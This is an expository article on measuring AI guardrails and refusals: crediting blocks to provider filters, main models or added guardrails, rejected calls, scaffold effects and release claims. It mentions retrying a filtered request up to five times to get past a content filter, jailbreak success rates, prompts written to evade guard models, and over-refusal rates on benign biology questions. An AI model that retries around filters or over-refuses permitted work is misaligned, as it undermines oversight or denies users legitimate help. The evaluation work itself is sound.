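A user asks a biology assistant for help with a dangerous toxin, and the assistant declines. If a company built the assistant on a hosted model, the provider's filter, the main model, or a guardrail the company added could have stopped the request. A tester who records only the final answer can't tell which one did. If the assistant refuses 90% of harmful requests, the company might renew its contract for the guardrail, even though the provider's filter may have stopped all the refused requests before they reached it.

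### Splitting the final result

Mahato proposes a way to assign the credit. For each request, P is 1 if the provider refuses it and 0 if the main model returns a helpful draft. D is 1 if the added guardrail then warns, redacts or refuses, and 0 if it lets the draft through. A request that the provider stops never reaches the guardrail, so D is 0 for it. I is 1 if anything along the access path intervened:

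I = P + (1 − P)D

When P is 1, the second term disappears and the provider gets the credit. When P is 0, I equals D.

To take wrongful refusals into account, Mahato uses pairs of prompts on the same task, one benign and one dual-use. Selectivity, S, is the share of dual-use prompts with an intervention minus the share of benign prompts with one. (If dual-use prompts count as unsafe and interventions as flags, S is recall minus the false-positive rate.)

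Write P(dual) for the share of dual-use prompts that the provider stops, and G(dual) for the share that the guardrail stops after the provider has let them through, which is the average of (1 − P)D. Define P(benign) and G(benign) the same way. Substituting the first formula into the definition of S gives

S = [P(dual) + G(dual)] − [P(benign) + G(benign)]

S = [P(dual) − P(benign)] + [G(dual) − G(benign)]

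The first bracket in the last line is the provider's part of the selectivity, and the second is the guardrail's.

### Two passes from one provider

The pairs in Mahato's main study come from *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of protein-design requests. It has 47 sets of prompts, and in each set the task stays the same while the target changes. For example, the benign version of one prompt asks for a protein that binds to a human receptor, and the dual-use version asks for one that binds to a bacterial toxin. Among the 19 models tested, Grok 4.20 was the best at separating the risk levels but ranked seventh by refusal rate.

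Mahato sent the benign and dual-use versions to two main models and put three guardrails behind each. Two were language models acting as moderators, and the third checked for surface features such as numbered steps. To pass, a configuration needed a selectivity reliably above zero and could intervene on no more than 20% of ordinary biology questions, with a margin for sampling error. Mahato fixed the rule in advance and required two of the six configurations to pass, and exactly two did.

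| Main model | Added guardrail | Final selectivity | Provider's part | Guardrail's part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Lexical rules | +55.3 | +55.3 | 0.0 | Passed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini moderator | +51.1 | +55.3 | −4.3 | Passed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude moderator | +10.6 | +55.3 | −44.7 | Too many interventions |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini moderator | +6.4 | 0.0 | +6.4 | Selectivity uncertain |
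| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Lexical rules | +2.1 | 0.0 | +2.1 | Selectivity uncertain |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude moderator | −72.3 | 0.0 | −72.3 | Too many interventions |

(All figures are percentage points. The guardrail's part for the two Claude moderator rows follows by subtraction.)

With Opus, the provider stopped all 47 dual-use prompts and 21 of the 47 benign ones. The lexical rules stopped nothing more, and the Gemini moderator stopped two more benign prompts. The moderator's valid verdicts on Opus's drafts were all "allow", so the two extra stops must have come from malformed output, which Mahato counted as an intervention when the prompt was benign. Both passes therefore depend on the same provider's refusals.

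The 0.0 is weak evidence against the lexical rules, though, because no dual-use prompt got past Opus, so even a perfect guardrail would have scored 0.0. The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash are more informative, since the provider contributed no selectivity there. The gains of 6.4 and 2.1 points amount to three prompts and one prompt out of 47, and both could easily be chance.

The Claude moderator's results provide little evidence about its judgment. On Opus's drafts, 62% of its output was malformed, and all of its valid verdicts were "allow". In an earlier exploratory round, paths with a Claude moderator reached a selectivity of +59.6 points when the moderator followed Gemini 3.5 and +27.7 points when it followed o4-mini.

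To learn about a guardrail, a tester should therefore put it behind a main model that often gives unsafe answers. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 1.6% of high-risk medical queries unsafely, while OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model, did so for 61.8%. Even a perfect guardrail could prevent only 1.6 unsafe answers per 100 of these queries with Llama, but almost 62 with OpenBioLLM.

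### The floor under false alarms

An added guardrail can stop more requests, but it cannot release one that the provider has already refused. If B is the share of legitimate requests that meet an intervention anywhere on the path, then

B = P(legitimate) + G(legitimate) ≥ P(legitimate)

because G cannot be negative. The provider's refusals are a floor that no guardrail setting can lower.

In the exploratory round, Mahato measured this floor on legitimate biology questions from a dataset about over-refusal. It was 33.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but zero for Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini. A company that will tolerate interventions on 20% of such questions cannot use either Claude model, whatever threshold it chooses for its own guardrail. If the guardrail wrongly stops 5% of the legitimate requests that reach it, the total for Opus 4.8 rises to

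33.1% + 0.05 × 66.9% ≈ 36.4%

The company would have to change the main model or get the provider to relax its refusals.

The floor also depends heavily on which questions are used. The two configurations that passed intervened on 3.7% and 0% of a held-out set of ordinary biology questions, but on 49% and 45% of the benign protein-design prompts.

Mahato then tested the same two configurations on 104 new pairs from another dataset, this time requiring that interventions on the benign half stay below 20%.

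| Access path | Benign prompts stopped (of 104) | Prompts that should be refused and were stopped (of 104) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus alone | 31 | 92 | +58.7 |
| Opus with lexical rules | 31 | 95 | +61.5 |
| Opus with Gemini moderator | 42 | 92 | +48.1 |

Both configurations failed. Opus alone had already stopped 29.8% of the benign prompts, so no guardrail could have brought the path under the limit.

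The lexical rules did better here than the failure suggests. Twelve harmful prompts got past Opus, and the rules caught three of them without stopping any of the 73 benign prompts that also got through. If the rules had stopped three of those 85 prompts at random, all three would have been harmful only about once in 450 tries. The rules probably add something, although their recall is low at three of 12.

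### Why accounting is not causation

Mahato calls the split "accounting over observed actions, not a causal estimate". It records which component acted first and does not show what would have happened without that component.

Suppose a provider would stop 80 of 100 unsafe prompts and a guardrail, working alone, would stop 70. Either one would stop 65 of these prompts, so together they stop 85. If the provider acts first, it is credited with 80 blocks and the guardrail with 5. If the guardrail acts first, the same guardrail is credited with 70 and the same provider with 15.

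The company deciding whether to keep paying for the guardrail should use the 5, because that is what it would lose by removing it. This as-deployed result holds only for that provider. A developer who wants to know how well the guard model recognizes harm should use the 70, which requires a harmonized test on all 100 prompts. In that test, a guardrail that screens prompts can receive them directly, but one that screens answers needs drafts from another model that will answer the prompts.

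Mahato lists further limits. The split into provider and guardrail parts came after the results were known, and it describes the provider's policy at one moment. The benchmark labels may not match what a sound policy would require. A planned repeat with a different provider stopped before producing any results because the chosen model was unavailable. The accounting also counts a warning the same as a refusal. Mahato tried to check automatically how much risky information remained in the delivered answers, but none of the automated judges met the accuracy standard set in advance.

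### The provider's filter or the main model

Mahato's P covers everything upstream of the added guardrail, so it counts blocks by a filter around the main model and refusals by the model itself together. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of AI agents on biosecurity tasks, separates them into API refusals and model refusals. It identifies API refusals by looking for each provider's marks in the record of a run. Anthropic returns "refusal" as the reason for stopping, while OpenAI and xAI use set phrases.

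Knowing whether the model or a separate filter blocked a prompt helps explain why scores change. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 398 biology prompts they should refuse for general users and 144 they should answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the first group in May and 73.5% on July 2. None of its refusals in May came from the API level, but almost all of those in July did. Google had probably added or tightened a filter, so the higher score is poor evidence that the model itself had become more cautious.

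SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports more recent shifts, which it also traces to API-level blocks. Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the prompts it should answer on October 29 and 56.7% on November 5, while still refusing about 99% of the high-risk ones. For a company using Opus 5.5, the minimum refusal rate on prompts that should be answered therefore fell from about 63% to 43% in a week, without any change to the company's own guardrail. Grok 4.7's refusal rate on high-risk prompts fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later.

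Testers without such marks have to infer the source. Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rate to the access path rather than the model's weights, partly because 99.8% of its strict refusals had the same reason code. In a smaller test with four alternative system prompts, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 points for the Anthropic models, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models. This is consistent with a separate filter, but a model trained to give stock refusals could produce the same pattern.

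A provider can also intervene without returning a refusal. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5 that sends declined requests to Claude Opus 4.8, so the agent receives an ordinary answer. The vendor reported that this happened in 20.9% of trials on one benchmark of command-line tasks. A tester who logs only refusals would miss all of these interventions and attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

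### Filtered and unfiltered models in one ranking

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the firm's Safety Index on December 1. The index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index covers only harms that are almost universally condemned, so testers rarely disagree about the right answer.

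Artificial Analysis ran proprietary models through their developers' own endpoints, with whatever filters those developers use. It ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. This as-deployed comparison is sensible for assessing misuse, because someone who wants to misuse a model can download an open-weight one and leave the filters off, but has to go through the provider to reach a proprietary one.

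The same ranking is much weaker evidence about which model has the better safety training. Suppose a provider's filter blocks 70 of 100 harmful requests and the closed model refuses 20 of the remaining 30, for a total of 90. An open-weight model refuses 75 of the same 100 without any filter. The closed model might refuse anywhere from 20 to 90 of the requests by itself, so it could be better or worse than the open-weight model.

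Artificial Analysis separates API refusals from model refusals, and in this example the split would show that the filter was responsible for most of the refusals. But it would not show how the closed model would have handled the 70 requests it never received. A tester also could not directly compare the closed model's 20 out of 30 with the open model's 75%, because those 30 requests are the ones the filter missed and may be harder to recognize.

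The index also doesn't measure how an open-weight model would perform inside a product with its own guardrail, which might shrink the gap considerably. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found no sign of working safety filters in the open models it tested, while commercial systems could block a request outright. A company planning to add a filter should test the open model with that filter in place.

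Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds within one attempt, such as 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons. A rate like this can be used to rank models by how hard they are to misuse, but it does not show what stopped the other 98.6% of attempts.

### Rejected calls

It is harder to tell which component blocked a text when the guard model itself is behind a provider's filter. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compares its guard model with eight closed services, including general-purpose models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When a tester sends one of these general-purpose models a harmful text to classify, the provider may reject the call before the model classifies it.

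Suppose a test has 100 unsafe and 900 safe texts, and the provider rejects 20 of the unsafe ones and 18 of the safe ones. The guard model flags 60 of the remaining 80 unsafe texts and 36 of the remaining 882 safe ones. If the tester resends the rejected texts once, 10 unsafe and 9 safe ones get through, and the model flags 8 of those unsafe texts and 1 of the safe ones.

| Rule for rejected calls | Recall | False-positive rate |
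|---|---|---|
| Count as flagged | 80% | 6.0% |
| Exclude | 75% | 4.1% |
| Count as passed | 60% | 4.0% |
| Retry once, then count as flagged | 78% | 5.1% |

An intention-to-treat analysis, which counts the rejected calls, gives the product a recall of 80% if it blocks text after an error and 60% if it lets the text through. A per-protocol analysis leaves those calls out and gives 75%, which is not the product's recall in either case.

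The provider in this example rejects unsafe texts ten times as often as safe ones, so excluding rejections removes many of the texts the test is about, whereas timeouts may be unrelated to harm. Counting rejections as flags gives the right figure for a product that blocks on errors, but 20 points of that product's recall come from the provider's filter. The guard model's own recall on all 100 unsafe texts could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. To narrow that range, the tester would need the guard model's verdicts on the 20 rejected texts from an endpoint without the filter.

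Marshall and colleagues count an API-level block as a refusal, along with any reply in which both the answer and the model's reasoning are empty. Three language models then judge the replies that have content. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the same prompts, also counts blocks and empty replies as refusals. Counting them this way matches what users experience, but a technical fault that returns nothing will raise the score on harmful prompts and lower it on benign ones.

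*Code as a Weapon* (2026), a study of requests for malicious code, excluded failed calls from the denominator when reporting how often each model gave a certain label. It traced 123 of the failures for one model, gpt-oss-120b, to a filter at the service that routed the requests. Of these, 115 came from one source of 520 harmful prompts, so the model's figure for that source omits 22% of the prompts, probably including many of the most explicit.

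*GMP* (2026), a benchmark for content moderation, excluded models from its main analysis if they too often failed to give a usable verdict. One of these, gpt-oss-20b, failed on more than 90% of items, usually by returning nothing. Excluding it makes sense in a study of how well models apply moderation rules, but a company considering it as a moderator would first need to know about these failures.

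Retries can weaken a filter as well as recover lost verdicts. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around AI agents, describes asking again up to five times after a content filter stops a reply. If a filter blocked a harmful request 90% of the time, with each attempt independent, the first try and five retries would give the request a 47% chance of getting through:

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

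Repeated attempts at the same prompt are unlikely to be fully independent. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) found that the filter of Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, let a prompt through twice and then blocked it ten times in a row. The researchers were looking for the passages that triggered the filter, so they accepted a single block as real but required three passes in a row before treating a passage as allowed. A tester measuring a product should instead use the product's own retry rule.

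Much of the disagreement over how to count blocks disappears if testers record the source of each one. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), an audit of models' stated safety policies, labels a request stopped by Microsoft's filter as a refusal but also marks it as a provider block. With this information for every request, readers can count blocks as flagged, passed or excluded without repeating the test. Retries need their own records because a second attempt may reach a filter that behaves differently.

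## Whether a result holds in another deployment

People often use test results to make decisions about a setting that nobody tested. For example, a team might compare guardrails on customer emails, and the company might later use the one that performed best to screen an agent that reads contracts.

Supporters of harmonized comparisons think that the effect of a single factor, once isolated, carries over to other deployments. If a guard model misses threats because its input window is short, it should miss them for the same reason in any product that sends it long texts. Defenders of as-deployed comparisons reply that configuration settings interact, so only a test in the target deployment counts as evidence.

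A simple model shows where they disagree. Write the score of guardrail m in setting s as

score(m, s) = average + a(m) + b(s) + c(m, s)

Here a(m) is the guardrail's general quality, b(s) is how easy the setting is for every guardrail, and c(m, s) is any effect specific to that guardrail in that setting. Subtracting one guardrail's score from another's removes b(s), so their ranking stays the same in a harder setting if the c terms are small compared with the difference in general quality. Supporters of harmonized conditions expect the c terms to be small, while their opponents expect them to be large.

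### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran the most detailed test of this so far, although it covers main models and not guardrails. Six models answered the same questions in four configurations. One was a direct call to the model, and the other three used a scaffold, the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines answers:

- ReAct lets the model reason in steps and use a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad.
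- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce has the model split the question into parts, answer each part separately and combine the results.

The study covers four benchmarks and 60,112 scored answers. Gringras registered the hypotheses and the main analysis before collecting data, but later added a model and replaced a benchmark that turned out to test factual knowledge instead of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Under the registered plan, a scaffold counts as equivalent to a direct call only if the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference is within 2 percentage points of zero, which is a stricter standard than finding no significant difference.

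The table gives the change in the share of safe answers, in percentage points, compared with a direct call.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench (refusing the right requests) | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| All four | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

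ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold are equivalent to a direct call on average, which seems to support the harmonizers, but only four of the 12 results for single benchmarks meet the standard for equivalence. The multi-agent scaffold's average difference from a direct call is close to zero only because a large loss on BBQ offsets gains elsewhere. That loss comes from too much caution. Accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage contained the answer, while it rose slightly when the right answer was "unknown".

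The models also responded very differently to the same scaffold. The next table gives the share of answers that resisted sycophancy. (Gemini 3 Pro is missing because an older Gemini model had answered those questions by mistake.)

| Model | Direct call | Map-reduce | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
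| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |

Opus's lead over Llama 4 shrinks from 38.0 points to 2.4, so the c terms account for 35.6 points of the original lead. Opus also drops from first place to third. The average change across the five models is 0.4 points, but that average would be useless to a company deploying either Opus or Llama 4.

### Lost answer options

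Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split a question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found option markers in 75 of the original questions but in only 8 of the 423 sub-questions. The model answered the sub-questions as open-ended questions, then received the options again at the last step and had to pick one.

Gringras tested whether the missing options caused the lower scores by putting them back into every sub-question, with a note to consider them. Five models answered 100 BBQ and 100 TruthfulQA questions with and without the options in the sub-questions.

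| Model | Safe answers, direct call | Safe answers, map-reduce | Safe answers, options restored | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options probably explain much of the loss for most of these models, although the added note may have helped too.

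Knowing the cause of a result helps predict whether it will hold when the scaffold changes. On 50 BBQ questions with DeepSeek, Gringras's map-reduce lowered accuracy by 28 points. A map-reduce chain in LangChain, a popular toolkit for building AI applications, gave the model the original question with each part and lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Someone who knew about the missing answer options could have predicted this smaller loss, while assuming a 28-point loss because both scaffolds are called "map-reduce" would have been badly wrong.

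Gringras distinguishes controlled scaffolds from production ones. The main study tests controlled scaffolds with the same questions and call settings throughout, and each result applies only to the implementation tested, including its internal prompts. Production scaffolds add document retrieval, more tools and custom prompts. The study also tested three production toolkits, but only on small samples.

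A separate experiment asked five models the same 220 questions with and without multiple-choice options. Without options, scores were 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 4.8 higher on BBQ, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The ranking also changed on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% with options but trailed it by 60.0% to 75.0% without them. A language model graded the open answers, while a program extracted the multiple-choice ones, so some of these differences may come from the grading.

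### How much weight the scaffold study can bear

Gringras's plan allowed scaffolded models 2,048 tokens per answer, but a configuration error limited every model to 1,024. Gringras excluded 625 empty responses, 519 of which had hit the limit, but counted unreadable multiple-choice answers as unsafe. In clinical-trial terms, the study therefore analyzes empty responses per protocol and unreadable answers by intention to treat.

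This choice could matter for individual models. Judging by the published sample sizes, about nine in ten empty responses came from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Gemini lost between 2.9% and 6.5% of its answers, depending on the configuration, a spread wider than the 2-point margin. Map-reduce lowered Opus's multiple-choice scores by 14.7 points if unreadable answers count as unsafe and by 10.7 points if they are left out.

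Gringras also estimated whether a model's average score would hold up with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The measure is a generalizability coefficient:

G = V(models) / (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between models, and V(error) is the variance that comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the test. G ranges from 0, where the averages contain no lasting information about which model is safer, to 1, where the models would keep their relative scores under any similar set of conditions.

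The estimate is 0.251, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, partly because it rests on only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raises the estimate to 0.58. These data don't show whether an average safety score is nearly worthless or very reliable, which is a good reason not to base a deployment decision on one.

Opus 4.6 was also the main model used to build the test software, which could have favored it. Without Opus, the average loss from map-reduce is 5.6 points, so the main finding does not depend on that model.

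The mechanism is relevant to guardrails because a guardrail that screens an agent's sub-tasks receives whatever the scaffold passes on, and a harmful request may look harmless once the scaffold has split it up. A test of the same guardrail on whole requests would miss this problem. The study doesn't show how many points of recall a guardrail would lose inside an agent, because it included no guardrails and most of its questions were multiple-choice, which guardrails rarely encounter.

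### Prompts that guard models had not seen

More direct evidence comes from the November 2025 paper *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, which tested guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but was right on only 33.8% of the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

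The two sets differ in their mix, since 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful but 500 of the 1,300 public ones were harmless. The published totals are detailed enough to work out recall separately. (The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.)

| Guard model | Recall, public prompts | Recall, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 90% to 91% | 29% to 36% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 49% to 51% | 46% to 53% |

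So the mix does not explain Qwen3Guard's fall, but it could explain all of Granite Guardian's.

Granite Guardian's stability is less impressive given its low accuracy. It was right on only 66% of the harmless prompts, compared with 91% for Qwen3Guard. It passed only 12.5% of the harmful prompts but correctly flagged just 49.9%, which implies that it gave no usable verdict on more than a third.

The reason for Qwen3Guard's fall is uncertain. Its training data may have included some of the public prompts, but the study could not prove this. The new prompts may also be harder, because the researcher wrote them in styles expected to get past guardrails. In either case, Qwen3Guard's stability across prompt templates did not predict its stability on new prompts. Its accuracy varied by only 1.0 point across seven templates, the least of the five models in that test, so a harmonized comparison that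 varied only the template would have rated it the most dependable.

### Simulated tests and 20,000 real conversations

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated tests of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with its live use. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Ash's main model can offer crisis resources in the conversation. A separate classifier monitors the user's messages for signs of suicide risk or self-harm and can display a banner with the same kind of help.

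The simulated tests used four published test sets and ran the main model without the classifier. On two of the sets, Ash and the general-purpose comparison models all scored close to 100%, so those sets were of little use for comparing them. On another, Ash gave harmful answers to 0.4% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm, but to 10.0% after a short follow-up gave an innocent reason for asking.

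For the live audit, the researchers sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them. A language model flagged 800 as possibly involving suicide risk or self-harm. The classifier had already caught 456 of those. Clinicians reviewed the other 344 and confirmed a risk in 80. The main model had offered crisis resources in 77 of these, and the other three, which were about self-harm, had received none.

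The classifier's recall on the flagged conversations was at most 85% (456 of 536, if all its catches were correct), while the whole system's recall could be as high as 99.4% (533 of 536). A test of the classifier alone would have counted 80 misses where users experienced three. The whole system's result depends on whether the classifier and the main model fail on the same conversations, which testers cannot learn by testing them on different texts. For example, one user invented a private code for levels of risk. The classifier missed later messages that used only the code, but the main model understood them and offered help.

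Three failures is a lower bound, because clinicians did not review the 19,200 conversations that the language model had not flagged. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of those contained a missed case, they would have to read about 3,000 at random and find none. All three failures were in the September sample, in which a single flag from four runs of the language model was enough for a review. In December, a review required three flags, and this stricter rule may partly explain why clinicians found no failures that month.

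Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three in 800 conversations. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of these conversations, and excluding those raises the rate to 0.56%. Neither figure can be compared with the 0.4% or 10.0% from the simulated tests, which measured harmful answers rather than missing crisis resources. The study therefore cannot show whether simulations overstate or understate the risk in live use.

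### Guardrails on production traffic

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the Chinese company Sangfor has run on customer traffic since March 30, 2026. Between April and June, the researchers collected examples of six new threats that had got past it. Three disguised familiar requests in new ways, and three involved kinds of content that the guardrail had not been trained on. After each threat appeared, an automated system generated training examples and retrained the guardrail, usually within a day.

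The table gives simple averages of the published F1 scores, out of 100.

| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | Six new threats |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 88.4 | 72.9 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 86.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 85.6 | 66.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.2 | 46.1 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 70.2 | 32.0 |
| Sangfor, March version | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| Sangfor, after six updates | 86.8 | 97.9 |

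The open models scored 16 to 38 points lower on the new threats. Some of this gap reflects language and policy rather than an inability to recognize harm. The traffic mixed Chinese and English, and one threat was misinformation about territorial sovereignty, which most vendors' policies probably don't cover. No open model scored above 27.1 on that threat.

The comparison with Sangfor's own guardrail is not a fair test of recognition either, because Ming and colleagues chose threats that the March version had missed, and the updated version, unlike the open models, had trained on examples of them. The results do show that the updates worked, with a gain of almost 40 points on the new threats. A customer who followed only the public benchmarks would have seen a gain of 1.5 points.

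The guardrail's operating point varied with the type of threat, so a threshold that seems too lax for one kind of traffic can be far too strict for another. On gambling content, the March version flagged 43% of the harmful texts and 18% of the harmless ones. On requests framed as role-play, it flagged 97% of the harmful texts and 67% of the harmless ones.

False alarms at Anthropic vary in the same way. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the company's guardrail refused little ordinary user traffic. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. If these rates held elsewhere, a service whose chemistry questions were 10% hard and 90% easy would have a false-positive rate of

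0.10 × 26.05% + 0.90 × 1.50% ≈ 4.0%

With an even split, it would be 13.8%. Reporting results by type of text therefore lets a company estimate its own rate from someone else's test, if its hard questions resemble those in GPQA. The company can then check the estimate on live traffic, as *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) did for later versions by measuring refusal rates in the first week after deployment. A refusal rate includes correct refusals and doesn't show missed attacks, which the paper looked for with human red-teaming.

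Sometimes a test that isolates one cause leads directly to a better product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state, for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One reason is that many of them average a score over all the tokens. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score +10 each, harmless tokens score −1 each, and the probe flags any text with an average above zero. A text of 100 tokens averages +4.5 and is flagged, but a text of 10,000 tokens with the same harmful passage averages about −0.9 and is not.

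Kramár and colleagues built probes that use the highest-scoring tokens or short passages instead, and these did better on long prompts. Google drew on the findings when it deployed probes in Gemini. But the probes also needed varied training data, and the new techniques did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

### Which effects have transferred

The direction of an effect has often carried over when researchers knew its cause. In another of Gringras's experiments, six models answered 300 BBQ and 300 TruthfulQA questions both directly and through chains of four calls. The chains differed only in their review instructions. In all six models, strict instructions to look for bias lowered BBQ accuracy, and strict instructions to look for misconceptions raised TruthfulQA accuracy. The size of the effect varied widely, with losses on BBQ ranging from 2.3 points for Opus to 22.0 for Mistral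 and gains on TruthfulQA from 0.4 points for Opus to 18.7 for Llama 4.

Rankings have carried over when the gaps were wide and the results covered many kinds of text. Ming and colleagues tested eight open guard models. Of the 28 possible pairs, 26 had the same order by average score on the new threats as on the public benchmarks, and the two that switched had been within 2.3 points of each other. The order was less reliable for a single threat. Llama Guard 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard 66.7 to 55.4 on misinformation about physical harm, despite trailing it by 12 points on the public benchmarks.

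Recall, false-positive rates and the effects of thresholds have mostly failed to carry over to new deployments, so the size of an effect has to be measured again in each one, as opponents of harmonization argue. Its supporters are right that knowing the cause of an effect is still useful there. A company that moves its guardrail from emails to contracts can reasonably exclude a rival that was 30 points behind, as long as the two guardrails have similar policies and support the same languages. It should retest the close contenders and set new thresholds on the contracts.

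## Which safety claims each design supports

People use guardrail comparisons to support at least six claims. For each claim, the table lists the design needed to support it and what would defeat the claim.

| Claim | Design it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| This guard model recognizes harm better | Harmonized: the same texts, harms that both policies cover, equal false-positive rates | The lead disappears under another reasonable template or on new texts |
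| This product would serve our users better | As deployed: each product as the customer's staff would set it up, on the customer's own traffic | The lead comes with too many false alarms, or the real traffic differs from the sample |
| Its lead comes from its longer window | Factorial: both products on whole texts and on equally short ones | The lead is just as large when both products receive the same short texts |
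| Adding it makes our service safer | The whole service with and without the guardrail, on the same requests | Other safeguards already stop nearly everything the guardrail stops |
| The service is safe enough to release | A test of the whole service against a limit on harm that the company set in advance | Too few trials, unrepresentative trials or an untested route to harm |
| The ranking will hold next year | Repeated comparisons over time, with a record of versions | An update, a new attack or a change in traffic reverses the order |

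### Claims about models and products

To claim that one guard model recognizes harm better than another, a tester needs labels that favor neither model, as well as equal settings. Suppose guard models X and Y each flag 800 of 1,000 unsafe texts. The tester labels the texts with a language model from X's family, which wrongly marks 100 of them as safe. X has the same blind spot and flags only 10 of those 100, while Y flags 80. On the 900 texts that keep the label "unsafe", the recalls are

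X: 790 / 900 ≈ 88%

Y: 720 / 900 = 80%

X appears to lead Y by 8 points even though the two models are equally good, and 80 correct flags from Y are counted as false alarms. People who do not know which model flagged which text should therefore check at least the texts on which the models disagree.

A company that claims a product would serve its users better has to count everything those users will notice, including delays and wrongly blocked requests, but it doesn't have to explain why the product does better.

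The claim about the longer window is causal. In the earlier example where two guardrails swap ranks, guardrail B lost its 5-point lead when both received the same short input, so the lead came from its longer window. If B had still led by 4 points on the short input, the window would have accounted for only 1 of the 5 points.

A guardrail makes a service safer only if it stops harm that would otherwise get through, so one that fails on the same requests as the main model adds no safety. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) makes a similar point about robots that have a separate safety layer to override dangerous commands. If the layer relies on the same sensors as the robot's controller, one faulty sensor can cause both to fail.

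A claim about next year's ranking is a forecast, and its reliability depends on how much the gap between products usually changes in a year. If one guardrail leads by 6 points and yearly changes in the gap are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, it has a 93% chance of still leading a year later, compared with 69% if it leads by 2 points. Few guardrails have been on sale long enough to estimate that standard deviation well, so it is usually safer to claim only that a product led on a certain date.

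*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a way to keep such a claim current. Each piece of evidence carries a record of the configuration, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on, and a change invalidates only the evidence that depends on the changed part. A new threshold, for example, would invalidate a recall figure but not a count of documents that exceed the input limit. Srivastava notes that nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions.

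### Safe enough to release

A comparison can show that one guardrail is better than another without showing that either is good enough. If a service receives 10,000 unsafe requests a month, a guardrail with 80% recall lets 2,000 of them through. One with 90% recall halves that number but still lets 1,000 through.

Srivastava breaks the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss per request = P(F) × P(H | F) × E[S | H, F]

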